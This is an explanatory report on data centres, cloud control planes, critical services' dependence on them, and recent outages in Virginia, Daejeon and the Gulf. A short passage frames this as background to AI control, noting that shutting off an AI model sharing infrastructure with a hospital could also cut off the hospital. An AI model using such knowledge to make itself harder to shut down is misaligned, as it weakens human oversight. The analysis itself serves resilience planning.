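# Critical infrastructure, data centres and AI control of computing

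## What is a data centre, and who controls the computing inside it?

A data centre is a building that houses computers and the power, cooling and network connections they need. Banks, hospitals, governments and telephone companies run much of their work in them, often on machines rented from a cloud provider, a company that provides computing, storage and software services from its data centres. Some of this work is part of critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would endanger lives, security or the economy. AI companies also use data centres to build their models and offer them to the public, and some data centre operators now use AI software to help run the buildings.

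Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated that the world had between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, roughly a third of them in the United States, a quarter in Europe and a fifth in China. Most are small. Between 335 and 1,325 could draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), enough for a large supercomputer or about 10,000 American households. Three companies already held about two-thirds of the market for rented computing, known as the cloud: Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 34 per cent, Microsoft Azure 21 per cent and Google Cloud 11 per cent.

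### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data centre at high voltage, and an on-site substation lowers it. A central distributor then supplies every part of the building. If the grid fails, batteries known as an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) take over at once, and diesel generators start if the failure lasts longer than a couple of minutes. Pilz and Heim estimate that the computers use 70 to 90 per cent of the power and cooling uses most of the rest. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a building without cooling soon has to shut its machines down. Air or water carries the heat out of the server room to chillers, or to towers that release it by evaporating water. Fibre-optic cables connect the site to the internet.

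The server room holds rows of racks, tall frames that each carry a stack of servers. A server is roughly a desktop computer without the screen and keyboard. It has general-purpose processors, memory and storage. Servers for AI also have several specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform the huge numbers of simple calculations that AI models need. People in the field call this processing capacity "compute".

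AI chips change how data centres are cooled and how they are protected against power cuts. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, puts the practical limit of air cooling at about 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes an AI site near Atlanta where a rack draws about 140 kilowatts and liquid flowing through plates beside the chips removes the heat. The site has no on-site generators or uninterruptible power supply (UPS) for its GPUs. Microsoft instead chose a place with a dependable grid supply, and puts the achievable availability at 99.99 per cent, which would allow about 53 minutes of interruption a year. Limited backup power is becoming more common at the largest AI sites, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and permits. This is a reasonable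 saving for computing jobs that can stop and resume, but not for a hospital.

### Who controls which part

The company that owns a data centre may not own the computers in it. Pilz and Heim found that one organisation owns and runs both the building and the computers in about 60 per cent of data centres. The other 40 per cent are "colocation" sites, where a specialised company provides the space, power, cooling and security, and other firms bring their own hardware. Whoever owns the hardware can use it directly or rent it out over the internet as a cloud service.

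A hospital might run its booking system on a machine rented from a cloud provider, whose servers sit in a building owned by a third company. The rented machine is usually virtual, meaning that it is a share of a physical server that software presents as a complete computer.

The building owner can see how much power each row of racks draws, how warm the room is and who comes through the door. It can cut the power or the cooling. It cannot log in to the servers and probably does not know that a hospital depends on them. Anything it switches off also takes many other customers offline.

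A cloud provider knows who holds the account for a rented machine, how large the machine is, where it is and how much processing and network traffic it uses. The provider can pause, disconnect or delete it without affecting other machines. The provider also has the hardware, but encryption, contracts and its own access rules may prevent its staff from reading data on the machine, such as patient records. These protections vary by service.

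The hospital is the customer. Its staff choose the software, read the records, decide who may log in and pick the area where the system runs. They normally cannot tell which physical server it runs on or who else uses that server, and they cannot repair it. A patient is the end user, and can do little more than see and move an appointment.

If the hospital adds an assistant that answers patients' messages, an AI developer becomes involved too. The assistant's model probably runs on different machines, perhaps in another company's data centre. The developer decides how the model behaves and when to replace it, and sees as much of the messages as the contract allows. The hospital decides whether the assistant can only draft replies or can also change bookings. If it can change bookings, it becomes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions with little human direction.

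Cruzes distinguishes legal control, which comes from ownership, contracts and jurisdiction, from operational control, which is the ability to observe a system, decide and act on it. The hospital has the legal right to its records, but companies its patients have never heard of have much of the operational control over the machine that holds those records.

Large AI sites are divided up in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, the property company QTS built Microsoft's Atlanta site, Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a likely user. Competitors also rent from each other. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that SpaceXAI, an AI developer, owns the chips at that site in Memphis, while its rival Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of its capacity. Such deals are often secret, according to Epoch AI, so an outsider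 may be able to measure a building from the air without knowing whose models it runs.

### Regions, backup sites and the control plane

Cloud providers group their data centres into regions, which are clusters of sites in one area, such as northern Virginia. Customers choose the region where their services will run. To guard against losing a building or a whole region, a customer can keep a copy of its data and some machines at a backup site elsewhere. Whether the backup works in an emergency depends a good deal on a layer of software that most users never notice.

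The control plane is the software that creates, configures, connects and stops a cloud's machines. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, when a customer starts a machine, the control plane has to find a physical server with room, assign a network connection, prepare storage, issue credentials and apply security rules. The running machine belongs to the data plane, which does the service's actual work, such as reading and writing files. Control planes are more complex, so AWS expects them to fail more often than data planes.

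Engineers try to build the data plane so that it keeps working without the control plane. AWS's *Static stability* says that a machine that is already running should keep running, and even restart, while the software that created it is broken. It also advises customers to set up spare machines in advance, because starting new ones during a failure depends on the component most likely to have failed.

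The principle has limits, because a working machine is useless if nobody can reach it. Google Cloud (2019) reported that in June 2019 maintenance software mistakenly shut down the programs that direct Google's network in several places at once. The network ran on its last instructions for a few minutes, then the routes between some sites lapsed and customers' machines in four regions became unreachable. The machines themselves were not at fault, since requests that reached Google's application-hosting service ran normally. In October 2019 a control-plane failure cut off about a fifth of the machines in one Google Cloud zone, although the design should have protected machines already running.

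A fault can also cause a cloud's automated systems to take working machines out of service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, machines already in use stayed healthy during an outage in Virginia in October 2025, but customers could not start new ones for hours. As AWS recovered, new machines came into service before they had received their network settings. Automatic health checks failed even on sound equipment, and the system removed that equipment from the directory used to route incoming traffic. Engineers had to turn off part of the automation to restore the capacity.

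A failure in one region can also affect others. AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* notes that creating or deleting a storage container in any region depends on the Virginia region, because names must be unique across the service. In the 2025 outage, some customers had trouble logging in to manage machines in other regions, though AWS reports that database copies in those regions remained reachable. A backup already running in another region is therefore much more useful to the hospital than a written plan to create one.

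### Training a model and running it

AI developers use compute to train models and to run them. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the finished numbers to answer questions or carry out tasks.

Large-scale training makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes how each GPU works on its own slice of the data and shares its result with all the others, and then every GPU updates the model at the same moment. One slow link leaves the other GPUs idle, so the chips sit close together, and the Atlanta building has two storeys to shorten the cables.

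Running a model needs less coordination than training one. A developer can place copies in several data centres and send each user to a nearby one. Cruzes rates training as hard to move between sites and running as moderately easy, with sustained rather than bursty demand for power. A halted training run loses the developer time and money, while a halt to a model in use is noticed by everyone relying on it. However, a model in use may have copies elsewhere that can keep running if one building is lost.

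The boundary between training a model and running it has become less clear. Training now includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the better attempts, so the model is running, and sometimes acting, during training.

### Sites built for AI

An ordinary cloud data centre runs a very large number of separate programs for many customers. Microsoft built its Atlanta site, and a sister site in Wisconsin, so that one job could spread across hundreds of thousands of chips, and eventually across several states. The largest sites of this kind now draw as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI gives these estimates for the five largest by power, and Epoch AI also tracks who uses them:

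| Site | Owner of the chips | Known or likely users | Power for computing (MW) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

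An H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Abilene has more compute than New Carlisle on less power because its chips are more efficient. The power figures leave out cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50 per cent.

For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, and a typical new data centre in 2023 had a capacity of about 20 MW. The estimates are rough, and Epoch AI expects four in five to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The ranking also changes quickly. On 6 November 2026 it still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle, and Microsoft's Wisconsin site should pass both, with 2,263 MW planned for 2028. Since 2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled about every ten months and the record for compute every seven,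 according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A gigawatt (1,000 MW) of AI data centre capacity costs around $38 billion, of which Epoch AI attributes $26 billion to the servers and their network.

AI data centres may be separate from the cloud that hospitals and banks use in some layers but not in others. The buildings can be quite separate, and Microsoft has laid a dedicated fibre network between its AI sites. Yet Microsoft also advertises the connection between those sites and the rest of Azure, and uses them both to train models and to run them for customers. It is unclear from the company's two accounts how much control software the AI sites share with the general cloud. This matters because shared control software turned local faults into widespread ones in the outages of 2019 and 2025. Smaller operators may not separate AI from other computing. Pilz and Heim thought it infeasible to divide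 the industry into AI and non-AI parts, because any given data centre may host both.

This arrangement raises two questions. The first is what fails if the computing stops, both for the hospital and for everyone else who depends on machines they do not own. The second is what happens if an AI system decides what the computers do. These questions become hard to separate wherever an AI model and a hospital share a building, a network or a control plane, because cutting off the model could also cut off the hospital.

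## Which essential services depend on data centres?

Almost every essential service uses a data centre for something, but the effects of losing it vary a lot. Some services stop at once. Bank transfers, for example, cannot happen without the bank's computers. Others continue in a reduced form for hours or days. A hospital can treat patients with paper charts when its records system fails, though more slowly and with more risk of error. Other services keep running, but staff cannot properly repair, bill for or schedule them. A water company can pump water without its office systems, but it cannot send bills or look up which pumps are due for maintenance.

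Most sectors depend on data centres in several of these ways. The table shows the usual pattern, although companies and countries differ. The entries for government, telecoms, emergency calls and transport are the least certain, because they are based on how such systems usually work rather than on measured failures.

| Service | Usually on local equipment | Stops at once | Continues in a reduced form | Continues, but without repair, billing or scheduling |
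|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and banking | Card terminals, card chips, cash tills | Transfers, online banking, most phone payments | Card purchases of essentials, for up to seven days in Sweden | Shops' income from stored card payments, which arrives late |
| Health care | Ventilators, drug pumps, many bedside monitors | Access to digital records, scans and results | Treatment on paper; US hospitals should plan for four weeks or longer | Appointments, staff rotas, insurance claims |
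| Government | Counters, paper files | Online applications and identity checks | Urgent cases by phone or in person, probably for days | Routine tax and benefit work |
| Telecoms | Masts, cables, exchanges | Calls and data, if the core network fails | Some calls over other networks | Billing, new connections, repairs |
| Emergency calls | Radios, vehicles | Automatic caller location and dispatch | Dispatch by radio and paper, for hours or days | Incident records, shift planning |
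| Energy | Turbines, circuit breakers, safety systems | Little, unless site controls need an outside service | Manual operation; the US goal is weeks or months | Forecasts, maintenance, billing |
| Water | Pumps, valves, chemical dosing | Little, with the same exception | Manual operation, with the same US goal | Chemical orders, maintenance, billing |
| Transport | Vehicles, brakes, most signals | Online booking and check-in | A reduced timetable, for hours or days | Crew rotas, maintenance records |
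| Defence | Weapons, vehicles, radios | Shared data held only in the cloud | Local operations on older information | Supply and maintenance planning |

Cloud services ran 36 per cent of all workloads (programs and services) in 2025, the same share as machines on organisations' own premises, according to an analyst in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. Much essential computing would therefore survive the failure of a cloud provider, though a hospital's own server room can fail too.

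### Payments and banking

A card payment normally needs approval from the bank that issued the card. The shop's terminal sends the request through the shop's payment company, known as the acquirer. *Offline payments*, from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, describes how the card's chip can sometimes approve a purchase itself when the request cannot get through. The customer inserts the card and enters a PIN, the chip approves the purchase if it is within a set limit, and the terminal stores the payment. When the connection returns, the terminal sends the payment on, the acquirer pays the shop and the bank charges the customer.

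Since 1 July 2026, most adult cardholders in Sweden have been able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card offline during disruptions of up to seven days. According to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026), customers need a physical card and its PIN, and they can buy fuel only at staffed petrol stations. Swish, a Swedish phone payment service, does not yet have an offline option, but the Riksbank is studying whether it could. Banks and shops agreed to support seven days of offline payments, but a real week offline might go less smoothly. The scheme covers only lost communications. If a data-centre failure damaged a bank's records, shops might wait much longer for their money.

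Banks run both their own machines and rented ones. As early as 2020, the Bank of England's *How reliant are banks and insurers on cloud outsourcing?* described firms using the cloud for tasks ranging from file sharing to managing fraud. The failure of one part can stop a payment. For example, a bank whose account ledger runs on its own machines might still have to refuse transfers if the cloud running its fraud checks fails.

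### Health care

Hospitals seem to keep more computing on site than banks do, though the evidence is thin. HIT Consultant reported that, of 36 health care organisations the research firm KLAS surveyed in 2025, over 80 per cent had less than half of their IT in a public cloud, and nearly 40 per cent kept at least 90 per cent on their own premises. *UK firms face major cloud outage risk, report says* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of large British health companies depend on the cloud for critical functions. This figure measures something different, because large listed health companies in Britain mostly make drugs and medical devices, while the public National Health Service runs most of the hospitals.

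The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 provides the best evidence of what hospitals lose when computers fail, although it did not start in a data centre. A faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed millions of Windows machines. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals by scanning their internet addresses. Of the 1,098 affected services it found, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring unborn babies, and 169 supported operations, such as staff rotas. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify.

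Most of the hospital services recovered within six hours, while about 8 per cent took more than 48 hours. External scans cannot show whether staff had a workaround, so the number of failed services does not measure how many patients were harmed.

Other outages last far longer. An official of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, put the average clinical outage at 28 days (Fierce Healthcare, *Is your hospital ready for a prolonged IT outage?*). This is hard to compare with the 2024 recovery times because cyberattacks can force hospitals to rebuild their systems. In 2023, the Commission was already advising hospitals to prepare for four weeks or longer without technology critical to life and safety (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2023). A readiness programme it launched with the American Hospital Association in May 2026 covers outages of 30 days or more (Othmer, 2026, *Cyber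 Resilience Readiness Program*).

Hospitals may find these planning targets hard to meet, because many staff are no longer used to writing prescriptions or ordering laboratory tests on paper. Tully and colleagues also note that hospitals often prepare too little for working without computers, and that medical errors become more likely when they have to do so.

### Energy and water

Power and water companies control their pumps, valves, turbines and circuit breakers with on-site equipment called operational technology (OT). This equipment can normally open a valve without a distant data centre, so power and water should keep flowing when a cloud provider fails.

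The weak points are ordinary office services that the control equipment has come to share. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance that the agency wrote with international partners, lists several:

- **Identity services** check who may log in. If they run only in the company's main data centre, an engineer standing beside a working pump may be unable to use its controls.
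- **Name and address services** let machines find each other on a network.
- **Time services** keep clocks in step, which matters when engineers compare events at different sites.
- **Virtualisation** can put control software on the same physical server as office systems, so a fault in that server stops both.
- **Backup services** hold the copies that staff need to restore a broken system.

The directorate wants operators to build local replacements and to practise disconnecting vital systems from every other network. In its example, a hypothetical electricity transmission company first blocks access by remote workers, then remote access from its own offices. Next it cuts every link between its office and control networks, then its less important links with other grid companies, and finally all remaining links. The directorate recommends testing all vital systems periodically, because testing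 only some of them may miss a dependency.

Disconnecting means that staff have to do by hand what systems used to do automatically, including exchanges with other utilities and with the organisation that schedules power stations. According to Simonovich and Beato's *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*, power companies also rely on data centres for forecasts and for deciding which power stations to run. A grid can run for a while on yesterday's plan, but the plan becomes less useful as the weather and demand change.

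It is unclear how long most companies could keep this up. The US cyber security agency, CISA, wants them to be able to deliver essential services in isolation for weeks or months, SecurityWeek reported. A year earlier, CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) was still urging operators to practise running their equipment by hand. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* asks American water utilities to find and remove any dependence on office systems that would break isolation, and to keep a paper copy of their isolation plan. Even with working controls, a company could run short of fuel, treatment chemicals or repair staff, because other operators would need them at the same time.

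### Telecoms, emergency calls and government

Telephone networks depend on data centres more directly. A mobile mast cannot complete an ordinary call without software known as the core network, which recognises the caller's phone, finds the other person and routes the call. This software usually runs in the operator's own data centres, though some operators have moved parts of it to a public cloud. If the core network fails, calls and data can stop even where every mast has power. In many countries a phone can still make an emergency call over another operator's network.

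Emergency call centres use software to locate callers and choose the nearest free ambulance. Without it, staff can write down the address and send a crew by radio, but they handle fewer calls and may send the wrong crew. The CrowdStrike failure affected emergency services in several countries, according to Tully and colleagues.

Telecoms failures would also make other failures harder to repair. For example, a water engineer who can run a pump by hand still has to find out which pump needs attention. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA tells infrastructure operators to assume that telecoms, internet connections and suppliers will be unreliable in a conflict.

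Government services vary more in how much delay they can tolerate. A tax office can extend a deadline, but a border officer has to decide whether to admit a traveller while the traveller waits. If many public services share one login system, its failure locks the public out of all of them, including those whose own computers still work.

### Transport and defence

Trains and aircraft carry their own controls, so an outage at a cloud provider does not disable their brakes or engines. Scheduling is more vulnerable. An airline needs to know where its crews are, whether they have rested and which aircraft are fit to fly, and it may be unable to operate without this information. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights after the CrowdStrike update, although the aircraft were sound. According to Salivio, 76 per cent of large British transport companies depend on the cloud for critical functions,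 the same share as in finance.

Defence is the hardest sector to judge from public evidence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*, a think-tank commentary, argues that two Pentagon programmes for sharing data and computing rely on the same commercial power and servers as industry. It concludes that the boundary between civilian computing and military command has effectively vanished, which is an overstatement because the United States also has separate cloud regions for classified work. Weapons and vehicles would still function without a data centre, but commanders might have to act on older information. The commentary doesn't estimate how long they could tolerate that.

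Moving to the cloud can also make a military harder to disable. When Russian missiles struck Ukraine's command infrastructure, Ukraine moved intelligence and targeting data to cloud systems and continued operating with little disruption, according to the institute.

### How concentrated is the cloud?

AWS had 26 per cent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined share fell from 63 to 61 per cent over the past year, while the market doubled in two years to $168 billion a quarter.

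This is weak evidence that essential services have become less dependent on the three. Some of the growth went to companies that mainly sell AI or the computing for it. SpaceX reached 3 per cent, and Anthropic and the AI cloud company CoreWeave each reached 2 per cent. A hospital whose booking system runs on AWS depends on AWS just as much when an AI developer sells more computing to other customers.

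The non-profit Cyber Monitoring Centre and the insurer Parametrix found that only 11 per cent of UK companies depended on the cloud for critical functions, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s largest businesses dangerously exposed to cloud outages*. These tend to be large companies, so the figure rises to 64 per cent when weighted by revenue. It exceeds 80 per cent in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London.

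The study also found that dependence is concentrated in particular places, above all the AWS regions in Dublin and northern Virginia. It estimated that British companies would lose about £1 billion in revenue from a 24-hour outage in Dublin and £650 million from one in Virginia. These estimates exclude losses to the companies' customers and suppliers.

AWS disputes this. It told Salivio that the scenarios have never occurred, and that customers can easily move critical work to other sites in the same region or to another region. The objection is partly valid for customers who already have a backup running elsewhere, but the market figures do not show how many do. The estimates are best read as results for severe scenarios rather than as a forecast.

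### Dependence through a supplier's supplier

A hospital may depend on a cloud provider it has no contract with. Suppose it buys booking software from one company and keeps a second company's messaging service as a backup for contacting patients. If each service works 99.9 per cent of the time, each is down for about nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for only about 30 seconds a year on average. But if both companies rent machines in the same cloud region, and outages of that region cause all their failures, both will be down for the same nine hours and the hospital will have no working backup during that time.

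The shared part may be several steps away from the service that relies on it. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) describes modern clouds as made up of many interdependent services, so engineers may have to trace a chain of them to find the cause of an outage. In *The Resilience Bill*, Tucker and Ramsden-Knowles (2026) give the example of single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many programs and may be outside the control of both the customer and the company that sold the program.

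Parametrix believes that most organisations have only a limited understanding of what they depend on. It sells insurance against outages and so benefits from this concern, but the claim is plausible because a contract normally names the supplier, and the supplier may change its own cloud or login service without telling every customer.

Official records cover some of these links. EU rules require banks and insurers to keep registers of their technology suppliers, including some subcontractors. Regulators used these registers to help choose the 19 companies they named as critical to finance in November 2025. The list includes AWS, Google and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The UK Treasury made its own list of four companies in July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing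 Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

It is less clear whether any government has combined such records into a map that also covers hospitals, power companies and telephone networks. A government might well keep such a map secret, since it would also show an attacker where to strike. A list of suppliers would not show which services are working at a given moment. Tully and colleagues know of no American public body, company or trade association that can monitor the country's health care technology in near-real time.

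### Dependence on AI models

Essential services have also begun to rely on AI models, though most of the evidence is about finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75 per cent of firms already used AI and that outside suppliers provided a third of the uses. The top three model providers accounted for 44 per cent of all the model providers that firms named, while the top three cloud providers accounted for 73 per cent of the cloud providers named. These shares may have changed considerably in the two years since.

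More recent sources describe a growing dependence but don't measure it. According to PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight*, a Financial Conduct Authority review published in July 2026 found that banks' ability to compete increasingly depends on access to AI models and computing, and warned of higher prices and restricted access. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) is more concerned with many firms failing together. If a whole sector builds on the same few models, it acquires a weakness that no single firm can see or fix on its own.

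A service can use an AI model without depending on it. By 2025 nearly two-thirds of American hospitals with the widely used Epic records system had adopted AI tools that draft notes from conversations between doctors and patients. If such a tool fails, doctors can write the notes themselves. A hospital depends more on the tool if it has used the time saved to book more patients, or has laid off the people who used to do the work.

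Tucker and Ramsden-Knowles, consultants at PwC, compare AI agents to a new kind of outsourcing. A company that pays another firm to answer its calls can usually hold that firm to a contract with an emergency plan, but one that gives half its calls to AI agents relies on a chain of models and cloud services. The consultants see no established arrangement for who would start or coordinate the response if the agents failed. PwC sells advice on such problems, but who would respond is a practical question for any hospital or bank that lets an agent change records.

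Public warning services may also come to depend on data centres. *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (2026) argues that the next generation of climate services will depend on models, chips and cloud platforms owned by a few private companies, most of them outside Europe. The paper counts early warnings among the functions that should remain public infrastructure.

A second model is a less dependable backup than a second copy of a database. The copy should give the same answers, but another developer's model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the hospital has to test it in advance. Both models may also run in the same cloud.

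The finance and hospital surveys counted how many organisations use AI, not how many services would stop or slow down without it. A hospital could test this by switching off its AI assistant for a day, with staff ready to step in, and recording which tasks they could not finish.

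## What has happened when large data centres failed?

A fire in South Korea, a software fault in Virginia and drone strikes in the Gulf caused three large failures between September 2025 and March 2026. In Virginia, almost everything worked again within 15 hours. The Korean government took weeks to restore most of its services, and some customers in the Gulf lost their data permanently. AI tools have caused smaller outages but are not known to have contributed to these three.

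### A software fault: Virginia, October 2025

The outage in AWS's Virginia region began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, when programs could no longer find DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), a directory that returns the numeric addresses of machines that can answer, but its entry there had become empty.

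AWS used two programs to keep the entry up to date. A planner regularly drew up a list of working machines, and an enactor copied the latest list into the directory. Three copies of the enactor ran independently in three availability zones, which are separate sites within a region that can back each other up. According to AWS, the fault arose between two of these copies:

1. One enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
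2. Meanwhile the planner produced many newer lists, and a faster enactor copied one of them into the directory.
3. The delayed enactor finally reached DynamoDB's entry and replaced the new list with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The faster enactor cleared away old lists. This deleted the list now in use, and with it every address for DynamoDB.

Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program acts first. AWS ran several enactors for safety, but this fault could not have happened with only one. The deletion also stopped the automation from applying further lists, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

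Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began. By then the fault had spread to the software that manages AWS's physical servers. This software holds a short-lived "lease" on each server, which it must keep renewing to place new virtual machines there. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two hours.

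When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. Many attempts timed out and went back into the queue, which made it longer. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new requests and restarting some of the management servers, and by 5:28 a.m. every physical server had a lease again.

New machines could now start, but many had no working network connection because of a backlog of network settings. The health checks described earlier then took working equipment out of service. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after it began, while Amazon says operations returned to normal at 3:01 p.m. Some customers' data-analysis systems did not recover until 4:05 the next morning.

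AWS's report covers its own products and does not name the customers who lost service. At call centres that use one of those products, Amazon Connect, callers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff could not sign in. British news outlets reported problems at Lloyds Bank and the tax authority, HMRC.

A hospital database on a machine that was already running could have kept working if it did not need DynamoDB, a new machine or one of the affected network services.

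The outage also affected AWS regions outside Virginia. Updates to and from DynamoDB copies in other regions arrived late. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region, because Redshift looked up users' permissions in Virginia. AWS switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage set off a debate among engineers about using several regions or leaving the public cloud.

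### A fire: Daejeon, September 2025

South Korea's National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs data centres for the government. On 26 September 2025 a lithium battery exploded during replacement work on the uninterruptible power supply at its Daejeon site, and the fire burned for nearly 22 hours. The fire directly damaged 96 of the 647 government systems at the site, according to Lee (2025), in *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*.

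Operators also shut down the other 551 systems, largely as a precaution, because the fire had disabled cooling and the machines could have overheated. The flames had therefore not reached most of the systems that the public lost that weekend.

The losses included the national postal service, the 119 emergency call service and public warning systems, according to *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025). This probably overstates the loss of the 119 service, since ordinary phone calls still appear to have worked, while reports by text or video and some location tracking did not. Health authorities lost automated nationwide reporting of infectious diseases, and officials could not use the identity cards on their phones to enter government buildings.

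Some of the destroyed systems did less urgent work. The Asia Business Daily's *Fifth-Floor Data Center at NIRS Destroyed by Fire* lists the government's internal document system, a database of national laws and a portal for public complaints. Losing them was unlikely to endanger anyone within hours, but it slowed much routine administration. Public offices stayed open, and the same newspaper's *No Major Chaos, but Public Anxiety Grows Amid Slow Recovery* describes the public as more worried than helpless.

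#### The missing backups

A system can have a standby server elsewhere that takes over almost at once, or only a copy of its data, which staff must load onto other machines before anyone can use it. At Daejeon, 4.3 per cent of systems had standby servers and another 2.9 per cent had only a copy of their data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. None of the 96 systems that the fire destroyed had a standby server.

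The worst loss was G-Drive, an online store for officials' work files. The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* reported that the government judged its 858 terabytes difficult to recover because there was no backup. The number of officials affected is uncertain. The news service MLex put it at about 750,000, but another report counted only about 191,000 G-Drive users. The higher figure may be the number of officials entitled to use the drive.

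NIRS had another centre, in Gongju, that might have helped. It had been storing backup data from Daejeon since August but had not yet opened. The Financial News editorial *Backup Activation Delayed Due to Budget Shortage* (2025) attributed the delay to a lack of money. Even with a complete copy of the data at Gongju, staff would still have had the slower job of building working services around it.

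#### A slow restart

By 7 a.m. on 28 September, staff had restarted more than half of the site's network equipment and 763 of its 767 core security devices, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. They then began restarting the undamaged systems in sequence and checking each service. The next morning, only 47 of the 647 systems were working, according to the newspaper's *As of the morning of the 29th, 47 out of 647 systems*.

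On the thirteenth day, 167 systems, or about 26 per cent, had been restored, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%* (2025). Even if all 167 were among the 551 systems without direct damage, 384 of those 551 were still unavailable. The interior minister, Yoon Hojung, said some were hard to restore because they were linked to the burned-out fifth-floor computer room.

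The government decided to rebuild the 96 destroyed systems on the cloud at another NIRS centre, in Daegu. It first expected this to take about two weeks. A day later it raised the estimate to as much as a month, according to Lee (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. The work continued into November.

Daejeon is probably the closest recent case to a deliberate emergency shutdown of a data centre that serves the public. The operators had good reason to switch off 551 systems and could do so quickly. Restoring them was much harder, partly because they depended on other systems that the fire had destroyed.

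### An attack: the Gulf, March 2026

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and a US-Israeli coalition, objects struck an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. AWS (2026) reported that the fire service cut power to the building and its generators while it fought the fire. This disabled one of the three availability zones in the UAE region. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites there, and that another drone had damaged a site in Bahrain by landing close to it.

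Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes on the AWS data centres and cited Amazon's support for the US military, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). AWS reported water damage from fighting the fires, in addition to the structural damage.

#### When the second zone failed

For about 17 hours the UAE region mostly worked as designed. Customers who ran copies of their applications in several zones could continue, and Amazon's main storage service, S3, worked normally. Other customers rushed to start replacements in the two remaining zones, so some had to wait or choose a different type of machine. For about 13 hours they also could not move the failed machines' public internet addresses to new ones.

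Then a second zone lost power. S3 can withstand the complete loss of one zone, but with two badly damaged, it failed to store or return much of its data. Customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region, even though the third zone still had power and its existing machines were running. AWS had been recommending the other zones, but now told customers to restore their systems in another region, ideally in Europe.

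Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that standard backup plans failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. Zones protect well against a fire or a local power failure, but in a war, sites in the same small country are likely to face the same attacker.

By 3 March engineers had changed S3 so that customers could store new files and read them back. Many older files remained unavailable because they were on machines in the damaged buildings.

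#### Which services stopped?

Several banks in the UAE had service problems on 2 March. According to ADCB (2026), Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its mobile app and call centre for about 48 hours, but its branches, cash machines, cards and web banking kept working. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reported delays or intermittent failures at Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, and outages at the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay.

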